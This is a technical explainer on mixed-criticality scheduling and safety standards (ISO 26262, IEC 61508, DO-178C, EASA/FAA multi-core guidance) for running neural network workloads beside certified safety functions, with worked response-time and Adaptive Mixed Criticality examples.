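# Mixed-criticality scheduling and running neural components beside certified safety functions

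## Safety levels, deadlines and neural components on one computer

A mixed-criticality system is a computer that runs software of two or more integrity levels on shared hardware. A function's integrity level sets how rigorously engineers must develop and verify it, and rises with the harm its failure could cause. For example, braking software needs a high integrity level, while a music player needs none. Researchers have studied these systems as a distinct subject since 2007, when Vestal, of Honeywell Aerospace, published the first method for checking that their critical programs finish on time. In *Mixed Criticality Systems*, a review of the work since then, Burns and Davis (2022) describe the basic problem as a conflict between partitioning, which safety assurance requires, and sharing, which uses the hardware efficiently.

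Neural components worsen that conflict. A neural component is software whose output comes from a trained neural network, such as a program that finds pedestrians in camera images or one that answers a driver's spoken questions. These programs put a heavy load on a chip's memory and now run beside functions that must not fail.

### Why separate computers became one

Carmakers used to add a computer for each new function. NVIDIA, which makes chips for automated driving, said that the driving and entertainment functions combined on its DRIVE Thor chip were usually spread across tens of electronic control units. Robot builders worked in a similar way. *Jiao* (Yen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots with microcontrollers for the motors and separate Linux computers for perception. Physical separation isolates programs with almost no extra effort, since a program cannot overwrite the memory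 or use up the time of a computer it does not run on.

Separate computers are also expensive, since each needs a housing, a power supply and cables. Burns and Davis give cost, space, weight, heat and power consumption as the reasons for consolidation in cars and aircraft. Yen and colleagues add that each new sensor or accelerator on a robot brings more wiring and points of failure.

Qualcomm (2026) announced in January that a single controller in the D19, the flagship car of the Chinese maker Leapmotor, can run the cabin displays, the driver assistance, the vehicle's network gateway and the body controls, which include lights, climate, doors and windows. The controller is one computer containing two chips of the same type. Its driver assistance is level 2, which means the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises. By May, Qualcomm (2026) was listing the D19 among production vehicles.

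Other cars already use a single chip for the cabin and the driver assistance. Qualcomm (2026) reports that its Snapdragon Ride Flex was in mass-produced vehicles across eight programmes in January 2026. Moyer, in *Qualcomm Integrates Cockpit, ADAS*, notes that the chip runs functions with no safety relevance alongside functions at two automotive safety levels, including the highest. Consolidation does not always remove the smaller processors. Vimal (2026), in *Infineon, Qualcomm sign agreement for central vehicle computers*, reports that Qualcomm and the chip maker Infineon agreed in November 2026 to develop a microcontroller-based subsystem for the Snapdragon Ride platforms.

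### Tasks, deadlines and budgets

A real-time task is software that runs repeatedly and must finish each run by a set time. A late result counts as a failure even if the value is right. The task's period is the shortest interval between the starts of consecutive runs, its deadline is the time allowed for each run, and its execution time is how long the processor needs to do the work.

*MCS Safety* (Heiser, 2026) gives an example of how a deadline comes under threat. A control loop reads sensors and commands actuators every 20 milliseconds (ms), and each run takes some milliseconds. A network driver on the same processor runs often, but only for microseconds at a time. The driver is less critical but more urgent, and it must interrupt the control loop to avoid losing packets. Giving the more critical program priority would therefore break the network.

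Suppose the loop needs 8 ms of processor time and has a 20 ms deadline, and the driver runs once every millisecond. The table shows one run of the loop under normal traffic, under a flood of packets, and under the same flood with a limit on the driver.

| Time since the run began | Normal traffic: driver takes 0.05 ms of each ms | Flood: driver takes 0.7 ms of each ms | Flood, driver limited to 0.2 ms of each ms |
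|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 4.75 of 8 ms done | 1.5 of 8 ms done | 4 of 8 ms done |
| 10 ms | finished at 8.45 ms | 3 of 8 ms done | finishes at 10 ms |
| 20 ms (deadline) | next run starts | 6 of 8 ms done: deadline missed | next run starts |
| 26.9 ms | | finishes 6.9 ms late | |

The loop's code and its execution time of 8 ms are the same in all three columns, but its response time changes. Response time is the time from the start of a run to its completion, including every wait for other tasks. Deadlines apply to response times, so an engineer who has measured the loop only when it runs alone cannot tell whether it will meet its deadline when it runs alongside other tasks.

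The limit in the last column is a budget, the amount of processor time a task may use in each period before the system intervenes. Heiser describes budgets of this kind in seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose core functions have a mathematical proof of correctness. A program in seL4 cannot run beyond its budget in any period. With a budget, the driver will drop packets during a flood, so the designer has chosen in advance to let the driver suffer rather than another function.

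The calculation still depends on the loop taking at most 8 ms. If some rare path through its code takes 18 ms, the budget on the driver no longer guarantees that the loop meets its deadline. Engineers therefore look for the worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest that a piece of code can run on given hardware. Burns and Davis point out that a task on deterministic hardware has one true WCET, but that engineers typically cannot know it with complete certainty. In practice the term often means an estimate, and a more demanding verification process tends to produce a larger one. Vestal built his method on this observation by giving the same task several time estimates.

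### Integrity levels and isolation

The automotive standard ISO 26262 has four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Below them is QM ("quality management"), the class for elements that need only ordinary quality control. Avionics software has levels A to E, with A the strictest. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines the aviation level as the rigour of the development assurance work on an item, not how often the item will fail.

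Scheduling researchers usually write "criticality" instead. In their papers, a task's criticality determines whether it is still guaranteed to meet its deadline when there is not enough processor time for every task, and it need not match the task's integrity level. Burns and Davis warn that papers and standards use the word in different ways.

Safety levels apply to functions because harm results when a function fails. A safety function is something a system must do correctly to avoid harm, such as braking on command, and it spans sensors, software and actuators. Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, quote the narrower definition in IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, which describes a safety function as one that should achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. Their examples are an emergency stop and a protective stop.

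Isolating components saves money because engineers can then develop the less critical ones to lower safety levels. If a music player can corrupt the braking software's memory, a failure in the music player can make the brakes fail. Burns and Davis conclude that, without protection between components, engineers would have to develop every component to the standard of the most critical one. This is hardly an option for a cabin assistant with a very large neural network. In 2022, Egawa and Mariani found only limited guidance on how to specify, design and verify AI systems for safety functions.

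The usual protection is a partition, a set of memory, processor time and devices that the system reserves for one program and prevents others from using. An operating system can create partitions, and so can a hypervisor, a layer of software that lets several operating systems run on one chip. Spatial isolation protects a program's data from other programs, and temporal isolation protects its timing. Under the FAA's definitions, a partition must not contaminate another's code, data or input and output, and must not take more than its allocation of shared resources. It must also stay within its allocated execution time whether the other processor cores are idle or all busy. The software that enforces the partitions needs at least the highest safety level of anything inside them, so a hypervisor that separates braking software from a music player must meet at least the braking software's level.

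Chip makers advertise this kind of isolation. Qualcomm (2023) presented Ride Flex with isolated virtual machines and a "safety island", a dedicated part of the chip for functions up to ASIL D. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon Cockpit Elite Snapdragon Ride Elite Product Brief*, which covers the platforms in the D19, describes driving functions as running "free from interference" but includes no measurement to support this, which a safety case would need.

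Yen and colleagues measured timing on a robot arm whose control loop runs 1,000 times a second. They recorded ten minutes of control traffic while perception software ran on the same chip, then replayed the same workload with the control software in its own partition. Without the partition, the largest deviation from the normal cycle was 321.5 microseconds, and about 2% of cycles were more than 50 microseconds off. With the partition, the largest deviation was 32.8 microseconds. This is good evidence that partitioning steadies a control loop, but weaker evidence about safety, because the robot missed no cycle in either recording and ten minutes may not capture the largest possible deviation.

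### The load that inference puts on a chip

Inference is one run of a trained network on one input. For a camera-based network, a run starts when a new image arrives. The processor prepares the image and sends it to a graphics processor (GPU) or a neural accelerator, a circuit built for the multiplications and additions that make up most of a network's computation. That device then runs the network layer by layer, using each layer's weights, which are numbers fixed in training, and the results of the previous layer. The processor converts the final output into a form other software can use, such as a list of objects with positions.

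The weights are usually too large for the fast memory next to the accelerator, so the accelerator fetches them from the chip's main memory, often again for every run. In that case, a network of 100 million one-byte weights moves at least 100 megabytes per run, or 3 gigabytes a second at 30 images a second. If the main memory can deliver 50 gigabytes a second, the average load is 6%. But the accelerator fetches as fast as it can, and if it took the full bandwidth, it would saturate the memory for 2 ms out of every 33 ms. Real networks spread the transfers out more, because the accelerator computes between them, and some layers reuse their weights many times while others use each weight once and wait mainly for memory. The traffic still comes in bursts, so a low average load is a poor guide to how long a burst can delay a program running beside the network.

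That delay can affect programs on other processor cores. Even if the control loop has a core to itself and no other task interrupts it, it has to wait when it needs data from main memory during a burst, and the waiting counts as execution time. The FAA warns that a program's WCET may increase significantly when other programs run in parallel on other cores. A budget of processor time doesn't prevent this, because the accelerator takes memory bandwidth rather than the loop's processor time. The system has to limit memory bandwidth separately.

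In *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy*, a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, Benz (2026) attributes the growing demand for memory bandwidth in cars, robots and aircraft to machine learning and the constant flow of sensor data. Benz identifies direct memory access as a source of problems for time-critical programs. Accelerators use it to move data without involving the processor, so an ordinary task scheduler cannot control the transfers.

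The D19 has two such loads, a large AI model for the cabin and a vision-language-action model for driver assistance. The second model takes in images and text and produces driving actions. Qualcomm says its platform can run both together, with the processor, GPU and neural accelerator working in parallel.

### Neural components with and without a safety role

The two models in the D19 raise different safety questions. If the cabin model only talks to passengers and suggests music, a wrong answer from it is just an annoyance. It can endanger the car only by disturbing other software, which it could do by overwriting memory, occupying the processor, flooding the memory system or blocking a device. These are all failures of isolation. Heiser requires that engineers be able to analyse the critical part without any assumptions about the less critical part. If the partition achieves that, an engineer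 could replace the neural network with a program that loops forever and writes to random addresses, and the safety argument for the brakes would still hold, because it does not depend on what the network computes or how often it is wrong.

The driving model is different because the car acts on its output. Suppose isolation works perfectly, so every inference finishes on time and no data is corrupted, but the network fails to detect a pedestrian. The braking function receives an empty list of obstacles and does not brake, even though no partition has failed. Temporal and spatial isolation control when a program runs and which data it can access, but this accident came from the content of a message that the braking function was supposed to receive.

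Yen and colleagues describe how corrupted numbers in a robot's perception network can lead to out-of-range outputs, which cross the partition boundary and drive the motors. Their design adds checksums, sequence numbers and timestamps to messages, and an independent partition that compares commands with preset limits and can cut the motors. Checksums detect damage in transit and the limits catch out-of-range values, but a wrong network output that falls within the limits passes both checks.

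When a safety function depends on a neural network, the rest of the system still needs protection from the network, but the network also needs protection from the rest of the system, including the cabin model that competes with it for memory. Stopping a model that overruns its budget can also have more serious consequences. If the cabin model is stopped, a passenger gets a late reply, but if the driving model is stopped, the braking function may be left without current information about the road.

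Whether a neural network merely runs beside the safety functions depends on where its output goes, and this can change for the same network. The D19's controller also handles the doors and windows. If a cabin assistant could open a door at speed, it would no longer merely run beside the safety functions, however well the hypervisor isolated it. An engineer who relies on isolation alone has to trace every output and show that none can cause harm.

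*Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report, makes a related distinction between AI inside a safety function and AI that controls equipment guarded by a safety function without AI. An example of the second case is a robot arm controlled by a neural network, with a conventional stop that cuts the power when a person comes near. The stop does not use the network's output, so isolation can keep it working. The stop's design determines whether it catches every dangerous movement the network might command.

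Egawa and Mariani list three arrangements, from the draft of that report, for networks whose output matters to safety. A conventional backup function can take over when a detector finds unsafe conditions, a supervisor can restrict the network to a safe set of actions, or several networks can vote. The first two are forms of monitor and fallback, in which a simpler, more rigorously developed monitor checks the output, and a safe behaviour replaces any output that fails the check. ISO 26262 has its own rules, called decomposition, for dividing a safety requirement between such a monitor and the component it checks.

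## What safety standards require of software that shares hardware

Engineers must show that programs on the same chip do not interfere with each other before they can keep a neural network out of the safety argument or divide a safety requirement between the network and a monitor. If they cannot show this, the safety standards hold every program on the chip to the highest integrity level that any of them requires.

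### The default rule in IEC 61508

The rule is clearest in Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software. *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?* (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2015), which compares safety standards with scheduling research, quotes the two central clauses. When a computer runs safety functions alongside other software, clause 7.4.2.8 requires engineers to treat all of the software as safety-related unless design measures ensure that failures of the other software cannot harm the safety functions.

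Under clause 7.4.2.9, when software implements safety functions of different integrity levels, all of it must be treated as having the highest level unless the design shows adequate independence between the functions. The engineer must show either that the functions are independent in both space and time or that the system controls any violation of that independence, and must document the justification.

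These two options lead to different designs. Suppose a robot's speech model shares a chip with the software that limits the speed of its arm. To show independence, the engineer must prove that the speech model cannot change the arm software's data or delay it past its deadline. To show control, the engineer can accept an occasional delay, provided that a separate timer detects it and cuts power to the arm soon enough. That works for a machine that is safe once it stops. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its engineers rely more on independence.

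Annex F of Part 3 lists ways to achieve independence in space: hardware memory protection, virtual memory, rigorous analysis of the design and code, and software protection for the program with the higher level. Esper and colleagues write that ideally no data would pass between programs of different levels. If data must pass, the higher-level program has to be able to check the integrity of what it receives, for instance by taking it through a one-way message rather than shared memory. An example of such data is the list of obstacles that a perception network sends to the braking software.

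Annex F also gives the software that separates the programs the same level as the highest-level program, because a fault in it could make them all fail at once.

### Freedom from interference in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 applies the same rule to cars. According to AUTOSAR (2024), an industry partnership that publishes a common vehicle software architecture, Part 6 of the standard, which covers software, gives engineers two options. They must either develop all of the software to the highest ASIL present or ensure that higher-ASIL components have "freedom from interference" from lower-ASIL ones. TASKING's *Freedom from Interference* (2021), a paper from a maker of software development tools, quotes the definition of this term as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. A cascading failure occurs when one element's failure causes another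 to fail.

In a mailing-list thread titled *A question about ISO26262*, Haworth (2017), of the automotive software company Elektrobit, doubted whether this definition captured what its drafters intended. Haworth quoted the 2011 edition, which defined a failure as the end of an element's ability to perform a function. Under a literal reading, a component that floods another with traffic while still doing its own job has not failed, so any harm it causes is not a cascading failure. Drew (2017) replied that anyone who refused to fix such a component on those grounds had bigger problems than the standard's wording. Another contributor, David, wrote that proposals for the second edition included guidance on "dependent failure initiators", meant to cover elements that operate normally but disturb others, for example through a timing conflict.

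A safety case has to consider the effects of normal operation as well as those of faults. The literal reading, which covers only faults, would exclude one of the main ways a neural component can do harm. An accelerator that saturates the memory while fetching weights is working as designed, but it can still make the braking software miss its deadline.

Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* points out that a component can also violate a safety requirement by disturbing another with the same or even a lower ASIL. For example, ASIL D software that takes too much processor time could stop an ASIL B warning from appearing.

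Annex D of Part 6 gives examples of faults that cause interference. The table groups them into three classes and adds an example of each involving a neural component.

| Class | Typical faults | How a neural workload could cause one |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | Blocked execution, deadlock, livelock, wrong allocation of processor time, wrong synchronisation | An accelerator fetches weights at full speed, and the brake control loop waits so long for memory that it misses its deadline |
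| Memory | Corrupted content, access to another element's memory, inconsistent data, stack overflow or underflow | A driver gives the accelerator a wrong address, and the accelerator writes a layer's results over the control loop's variables |
| Exchange of information | Lost, delayed, repeated or corrupted messages | An inference finishes late, and the braking software reads the obstacle list from the previous image as if it were new |

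Ordinary memory protection would miss the memory fault in the table because it checks only the processor's accesses, and the accelerator writes to memory directly. The system needs another hardware unit to check the accelerator's accesses. AUTOSAR warns that using its safety mechanisms does not imply compliance with ISO 26262, and that engineers can still build unsafe systems with them.

An obstacle list that arrives intact and on time but omits a pedestrian fits none of the three classes. The draft of the standard's next edition (ISO, 2026) again excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems from its scope. Engineers have to deal with wrong outputs by other means, including ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, and decomposition under Part 9.

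Some suppliers try to show that a program will not interfere with other software, instead of isolating it. In its *Best Practice Guideline*, ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, calls software "silent" if it does not interfere with other software's memory, for instance because it checks index values and pointers. "Implicitly safe" software also has dedicated timing properties. Both labels apply only under the conditions in the software's safety manual. A supplier can realistically demonstrate these properties for a small driver, but an inference library is far larger and its timing depends on the network it runs. It is usually easier to build isolation that still works when the neural software malfunctions.

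### Partitioning in DO-178C

DO-178C, the standard for avionics software, sets a program's level by the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, meaning multiple deaths or the loss of the aircraft, and level E is for software whose failure has no effect on safety. If engineers cannot show that components are sufficiently independent, they must treat them as a single component and give it the strictest level that any of them needs.

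Partitioning is the main way to show independence. Esper and colleagues list five requirements:

- A component must not contaminate the code, input and output, or stored data of a component in another partition.
- A component may use processor time only during its scheduled period of execution.
- A hardware failure within one partition must not cause failures in the others.
- Software that provides the partitioning must have at least the highest level of any component in the partitions.
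- If hardware provides the partitioning, engineers must assess it to show that its failure would not affect the partitioned software and, through it, the aircraft's safety.

On a single-core processor, limiting each partition to its time slot provides most of the temporal isolation required, because only one partition runs at a time. Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools for avionics software, notes that DO-178C and ARINC 653, the specification for partitioned avionics operating systems, date from the single-core era. The company says ARINC 653 scheduling is enough to isolate partitions on one core but not on several, where programs that keep to their slots still compete for memory.

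### Interference channels and robust partitioning

Aviation regulators dealt with this problem in separate guidance. *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), from Europe's EASA, and the FAA's AC 20-193 (2024) have nearly identical objectives. They describe one acceptable way to show compliance, and an applicant may propose another. They apply to processors with at least two active cores if any of the software, or the hardware that contains the processor, is at level A, B or C.

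The guidance centres on interference channels. EASA defines one as "a platform property that may cause interference between software applications or tasks". Applicants start by fixing the configuration of the chip. They document which cores are active, how fast they run, how the chip shares its cache and interconnect, and whether a power-saving feature can change the clock speed. They then identify the channels, such as shared memory, caches, interconnects and peripherals. They mitigate the interference and verify that the mitigations work. A channel that cannot affect the software in the final configuration needs no mitigation. Applicants must handle any channel discovered late in the project in the same way as the others.

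For levels A and B, applicants must also show that total demand on shared resources stays within what the chip can supply in the worst case, with all software running. EASA considers tests on the real chip more likely to reveal errors than simulations, because the mechanisms through which programs interfere are proprietary.

Regulators say a platform has robust partitioning if each partition keeps to its own data and its allocation of shared resources and execution time, whatever the other cores are doing. Applicants who prove this can verify the applications separately, testing each one and determining its worst-case execution time (WCET) without running the software on the other cores.

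On any other platform, the applicant may separately verify only software that it has shown to be protected from interference. It must test everything else on the real chip with all of the software running. It must also determine the worst-case execution time of this remaining software by analysis and confirm it with a test under those same conditions.

Robust partitioning matters especially for neural components, because developers often retrain and replace them. A new network may have larger layers and produce different memory traffic. The WCET of the flight software remains valid under robust partitioning as long as the new network stays within its allocation. Without robust partitioning, the new network changes the conditions under which the flight software was tested, so engineers may have to repeat the tests.

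The applicant may skip the interference analysis if nothing on the chip is above level C and the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning. An applicant who skips it cannot verify components separately.

The guidance is less clear about accelerators. It exempts cores linked only by a conventional avionics databus, with no shared memory, cache or interconnect. EASA includes in this category cores that act only as co-processors or graphics processors under another core's control, but a GPU that shares main memory with the processor cores has one of the links that the exemption rules out. The guidance also requires applicants to show that the software has enough time when all of the chip's software and hardware is running, and it defines a hardware component as any part that can access shared resources independently. A neural accelerator that fetches its own data fits this definition,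 so the safer reading is that its traffic belongs in the interference analysis.

Both regulators assume that software stays on the core it was assigned to at start-up. An applicant who wants to move programs between cores during operation must justify it, for example by showing that the system switches only between configurations that engineers have qualified in advance. This would restrict any scheduler that moves tasks to another core when a task overruns. The guidance also does not cover simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several threads at once. The FAA says industry and regulators do not yet have enough experience with it.

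### Timing techniques in the standards

Annex F of IEC 61508-3 lists four kinds of technique for independence in time:

- **Deterministic scheduling** follows a timetable that engineers fix in advance. A control loop might run for the first 8 ms of every 20 ms cycle, for example, and other programs would share the rest.
- **Strict priority scheduling** always runs the ready task with the highest priority. It needs a mechanism against priority inversion, in which a high-priority task waits for a lock held by a low-priority task while tasks in between keep the lock's holder from running.
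- **Time fences** terminate a program that exceeds its time budget.
- **Time slicing** gives every process a regular turn, so that none goes without processor time.

ISO 26262's Annex D also lists cyclic, time-triggered and fixed-priority scheduling, along with monitoring of how much processor time a program uses, whether its steps run in the right order and how often events arrive. Monitoring the arrival rate would detect the flood of network packets that can make a control loop miss its deadline.

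A monitor is useful only if the fault it is meant to detect cannot also stop it. Under DO-178C, a monitor must be independent of the function it watches. Esper and colleagues give the example of a monitor for missed deadlines, which must not be exposed to the same source of blocking as the tasks it monitors. A timer program that had to fetch its code from the same saturated memory as the control loop would raise the alarm late.

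Programs can also delay each other through locks. Esper and colleagues stress that engineers must include the time needed to access a shared resource when they check whether tasks meet their deadlines. If a safety function shares an accelerator with a cabin assistant and the accelerator cannot interrupt an inference, the safety function may have to wait for a whole inference to finish.

An engineer can use all of these techniques with a single time estimate for each task. ISO 26262 requires an upper estimate of the execution time, storage and communication that the software needs. IEC 61508 includes performance modelling, in which engineers calculate worst-case response times from the demands of each process. Esper and colleagues report that engineers often add a large margin, and that 50% is not uncommon.

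Burns and Davis describe a different task model, in which each task can have several execution-time estimates, one for each criticality level, and the system changes mode when a task runs longer than one of its smaller estimates. None of the three standards prescribes this kind of scheduler, and Esper and colleagues found no explicit requirements for mixed-criticality systems in any of them.

A designer could still argue that such a scheduler controls violations of independence in time, an approach that clause 7.4.2.9 allows. The designer would have to show that an overrun by a less critical task cannot harm a critical one, including during a mode change. The designer would also have to develop the scheduler to the highest level on the chip. Critics of the scheduling research dispute how far its models support the designer's argument.

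### The next edition of ISO 26262

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current in December 2026. ISO confirmed Part 6, which covers software, in 2024 and is now working on a third edition of the standard. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, so voting runs into January 2027. The other parts may not all be at the same stage. The German standards body DIN lists Part 2 as a draft international standard and Part 6 as a working draft, but its entries are undated.

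The ballot came earlier than some in the industry expected. In July, the training company Omnex forecast in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) that the ballot would begin at the end of 2027 and that publication would follow in the second quarter of 2028. The testing and certification company UL Solutions (2024) had expected publication in 2027. Its preview, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容*, anticipated new guidance on training data, alignment with ISO/PAS 8800, and changes that would make Part 6 easier to apply to machine learning.

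Cars already in development will not have to meet the new rules. The draft exempts systems whose development began before the new edition's publication.

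## How mixed-criticality schedulers guarantee deadlines

Engineers can meet the timing requirements in the standards by reserving enough processor time for each task's estimated worst case. This is safe but wasteful, because tasks usually use much less time than that. A mixed-criticality scheduler lets less critical tasks use the spare time and reclaims it when a critical task needs it. Before the system runs, engineers have to prove that the scheduler will always reclaim the time early enough for critical tasks to meet their deadlines.

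### Several time estimates for one task

Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, conjectured that estimates of a task's worst-case execution time (WCET) grow with the level of assurance engineers need. For less critical software, engineers might use the longest time they saw in tests of normal operation. For more critical software, they might write tests that provoke long runs, and at the highest level they might trace paths through the code and count processor cycles. Using all of these methods on one task would give them several WCET estimates for the same code.

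Vestal had timing data from three Honeywell avionics systems. The time budgets that these systems enforced were on average 21.4%, 71.5% and 33.9% above the longest times measured in tests, which left plenty of time to reclaim. In the one system that Vestal listed task by task, the margins were between 15% and 19% at level A, the strictest, and between zero and 48% at level D. These data do not test the conjecture, because a test would require engineers to analyse the same tasks to several levels of assurance.

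Baruah, Li and Stougie show in *Towards the design of certifiable mixed-criticality systems* how a second estimate of a job's worst-case execution time (WCET) helps. An unmanned aircraft has a flight-control job and a surveillance job, both ready at time 0 and due by time 10. The aviation authority cares only about flight control and cautiously estimates its WCET at 6. The customer wants both jobs to work, but accepts less rigorous estimates of 3 for flight control and 5 for surveillance. Reserving 6 units for flight control and 5 for surveillance would take 11, which exceeds the deadline. But running flight control first satisfies both parties. Flight control finishes by time 6 under the authority's estimate. Under the customer's estimates, it finishes by time 3 and surveillance by time 8.

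Vestal's own scheduler never dropped work. To check whether a task would meet its deadline, the engineer used execution-time estimates for every task at the criticality level of the task being checked. A less critical task that could interrupt a critical one therefore needed an estimate with the critical task's level of assurance. Vestal expected the operating system to provide that assurance by enforcing a time budget, since nobody can rule out an infinite loop in software that has had little verification.

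### The two-level model

Most later research uses only two levels of criticality, HI and LO. Each task has five parameters:

- T is the period.
- D is the deadline.
- C(LO) is the smaller estimate of the execution time.
- C(HI) is the larger estimate, with more assurance behind it.
- L is the task's criticality, HI or LO.

Each run of a task is a job, and a job's release is the moment it becomes ready to run. A LO task needs only C(LO), because the system can stop any of its jobs that run longer.

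*Analysis-Runtime Co-design for Adaptive Mixed Criticality Scheduling* (Bate, Burns and Davis, 2022) sets out what the scheduler must guarantee in each mode. In LO mode, every job meets its deadline as long as no job runs for longer than its C(LO). HI mode begins when a job of a HI task has run for its C(LO) without finishing. From then on, the scheduler guarantees only that jobs of HI tasks meet their deadlines, as long as none of them runs for longer than its C(HI).

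The model does not cover a job that exceeds C(HI). Bate and colleagues have the operating system abort such a job, while Guo, Sruti and colleagues, in *Sustainability in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, class the situation as erroneous and guarantee nothing. The HI tasks are therefore safe only if C(HI) is a true upper bound, and mixed-criticality scheduling does not make that bound easier to obtain. If C(LO) is too small, the system switches to HI mode more often and loses more LO work, but the HI tasks still meet their deadlines. The safety case for the HI tasks can therefore rest on C(HI) and on the timer that detects when a job reaches C(LO), while engineers choose C(LO) from ordinary measurements.

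### Adaptive Mixed Criticality

The best-known scheduler for this model is Adaptive Mixed Criticality (AMC), which Baruah, Burns and Davis, in *Response-Time Analysis for Mixed Criticality Systems*, introduced in 2011. It uses strict priority scheduling on one processor core. The engineer fixes the priorities in advance, and a higher-priority job interrupts a lower one. AMC adds the following rules:

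1. The system starts in LO mode, in which jobs of all tasks can run.
2. A timer measures how long each job has actually executed, leaving out the time it spent waiting for other tasks.
3. If a job reaches its C(LO) without finishing, the system switches to HI mode.
4. In HI mode only HI tasks run, in the same priority order as before.
5. The system returns to LO mode when the core has no work left.

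The 2011 paper only suggested the last rule, but later work uses it as standard. The rules for an overrunning LO task have also changed. Under the 2011 rules, any overrun could cause a mode switch, so one slow LO task could shut down all the other LO tasks. In the version that Bate and colleagues describe, the operating system aborts a LO job that uses up its budget, and only a HI task can cause a switch. This suits a neural component that sometimes runs long better, because it loses only its own result and the other LO tasks keep running.

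Engineers check an AMC system before it runs with a test called AMC-rtb, which stands for "response time bound". It uses two equations. The LO equation gives the longest response time of task i in LO mode:

Rᵢ(LO) = Cᵢ(LO) + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ(LO) / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(LO)

The sum covers every task j with a higher priority than task i. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so ⌈R / T⌉ is the most times a higher-priority task can start during the response time. Because the unknown R appears on both sides, the engineer starts with R equal to C, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new R, and repeats until R stops changing or exceeds the deadline.

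The HI equation applies only to HI tasks, and covers the mode switch as well as HI mode:

Rᵢ(HI) = Cᵢ(HI) + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ(HI) / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ(HI) + Σₖ ⌈Rᵢ(LO) / Tₖ⌉ × Cₖ(LO)

Here j indexes the higher-priority HI tasks and k the higher-priority LO tasks. The HI tasks can interrupt task i throughout its response time, but the LO tasks can do so only up to Rᵢ(LO). If task i is still unfinished at that point, some job must have exceeded its C(LO). The system must therefore already have switched to HI mode, in which no LO job can run.

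Checking the two modes separately would miss some failures, because a system can meet every deadline within each mode and still miss one during the switch (Burns and Davis, 2017, *A Survey of Research into Mixed Criticality Systems*). By the time the system switches, the LO tasks have already used some of the time that the HI tasks need.

AMC-rtb overestimates the response time because it counts every higher-priority HI job at C(HI), including jobs that finished normally before the switch. An exact test looks impractical because it would have to try every possible pattern of releases. In a three-task example by Baruah and colleagues, delaying one release of a task by 4 units lengthened another task's response time from 50 to 52. For the task whose response time grew, AMC-rtb gives a bound of 90 (the paper prints 85, an arithmetic error). AMC-max, a finer test that tries each release of a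 LO task as the possible moment of the switch, gives 59. On randomly generated task sets, though, AMC-max accepted only slightly more than AMC-rtb. Bate and colleagues report that the avionics industry considers AMC-rtb good enough.

### Neural post-processing beside a control task

Suppose a LO task turns a neural network's raw output into a list of objects and shares a core with a HI control task. All times are in milliseconds.

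| Task | L | T | D | C(LO) | C(HI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-processing | LO | 10 | 9 | 4 | – |
| Control | HI | 18 | 18 | 6 | 12 |

If the control task has the higher priority, the post-processing task may have to wait for it. Even with the smaller estimate for the control task, the post-processing task's response time is 4 + 6 = 10 ms, which exceeds its 9 ms deadline.

If the post-processing task has the higher priority and the system never drops it, it can run twice before a long control job finishes. The control task's response time is then 12 + 2 × 4 = 20 ms, which exceeds its 18 ms deadline. No other scheduler could reserve the full time for both tasks either, because the post-processing task would need 4/10 of the core and the control task 12/18, about 107% in total.

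AMC can schedule both tasks with the post-processing task at the higher priority. That task's response time is 4 ms. In the LO equation for the control task, R starts at 6, and one release of the post-processing task raises it to 6 + 4 = 10. Because 10/10 is exactly 1, no further release is added, and R(LO) is 10 ms. The HI equation includes the same single release, so R(HI) = 12 + 4 = 16 ms, which is within the 18 ms deadline.

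The table shows what happens when both tasks start at time 0 and the control job needs its full 12 ms.

| Time | Post-processing never dropped | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 ms | Post-processing runs | Post-processing runs |
| 4–10 ms | Control runs for 6 ms | Control runs for 6 ms and has not finished, so the system switches to HI mode |
| 10–14 ms | Post-processing runs again | Control continues; the system drops the new post-processing job |
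| 14–16 ms | Control continues | Control finishes at 16 ms |
| 16–18 ms | Control continues and misses its deadline | The core is idle and the system returns to LO mode |
| 18–20 ms | Control finishes 2 ms late | The next control job starts |

The system loses one object list. The next post-processing job starts at 20 ms and finishes at 24 ms, so 20 ms pass between two lists instead of the usual 10. Any function that reads the list has to tolerate the gap. Some engineers object to dropping LO tasks at all.

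The margins in this example are very uneven. The control task's C(HI) could rise to 14 ms before the test failed. But if the post-processing budget rose from 4 ms to 4.1 ms, R(LO) would pass 10 ms, so a second post-processing job could run before the switch. R(LO) would then be 14.2 ms and R(HI) 20.2 ms, and the control task could miss its deadline. A developer who installs a slightly slower post-processing program therefore can't simply increase its budget to match. If the budget stays at 4 ms, the control task still meets its deadline, but the system cuts off any post-processing job that runs longer than that.

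### Assigning the priorities

When each task has only one time estimate and no deadline is longer than its period, engineers can give the highest priority to the task with the shortest deadline. If any fixed order works, this one does. Vestal showed with a two-task example that the rule can fail when tasks have several estimates. Task X has level B and a deadline of 2. It needs 1 unit of time by its level-B estimate and 2 by its level-A estimate. Task Y has level A and a deadline of 4, and needs 1 unit by either estimate. The rule gives X the higher priority because its deadline is shorter, but by the level-A estimate X then uses the whole processor and leaves no time for Y. If Y has the higher priority instead, Y finishes by 1 and X finishes by 2 under its level-B estimate, so both meet their deadlines.

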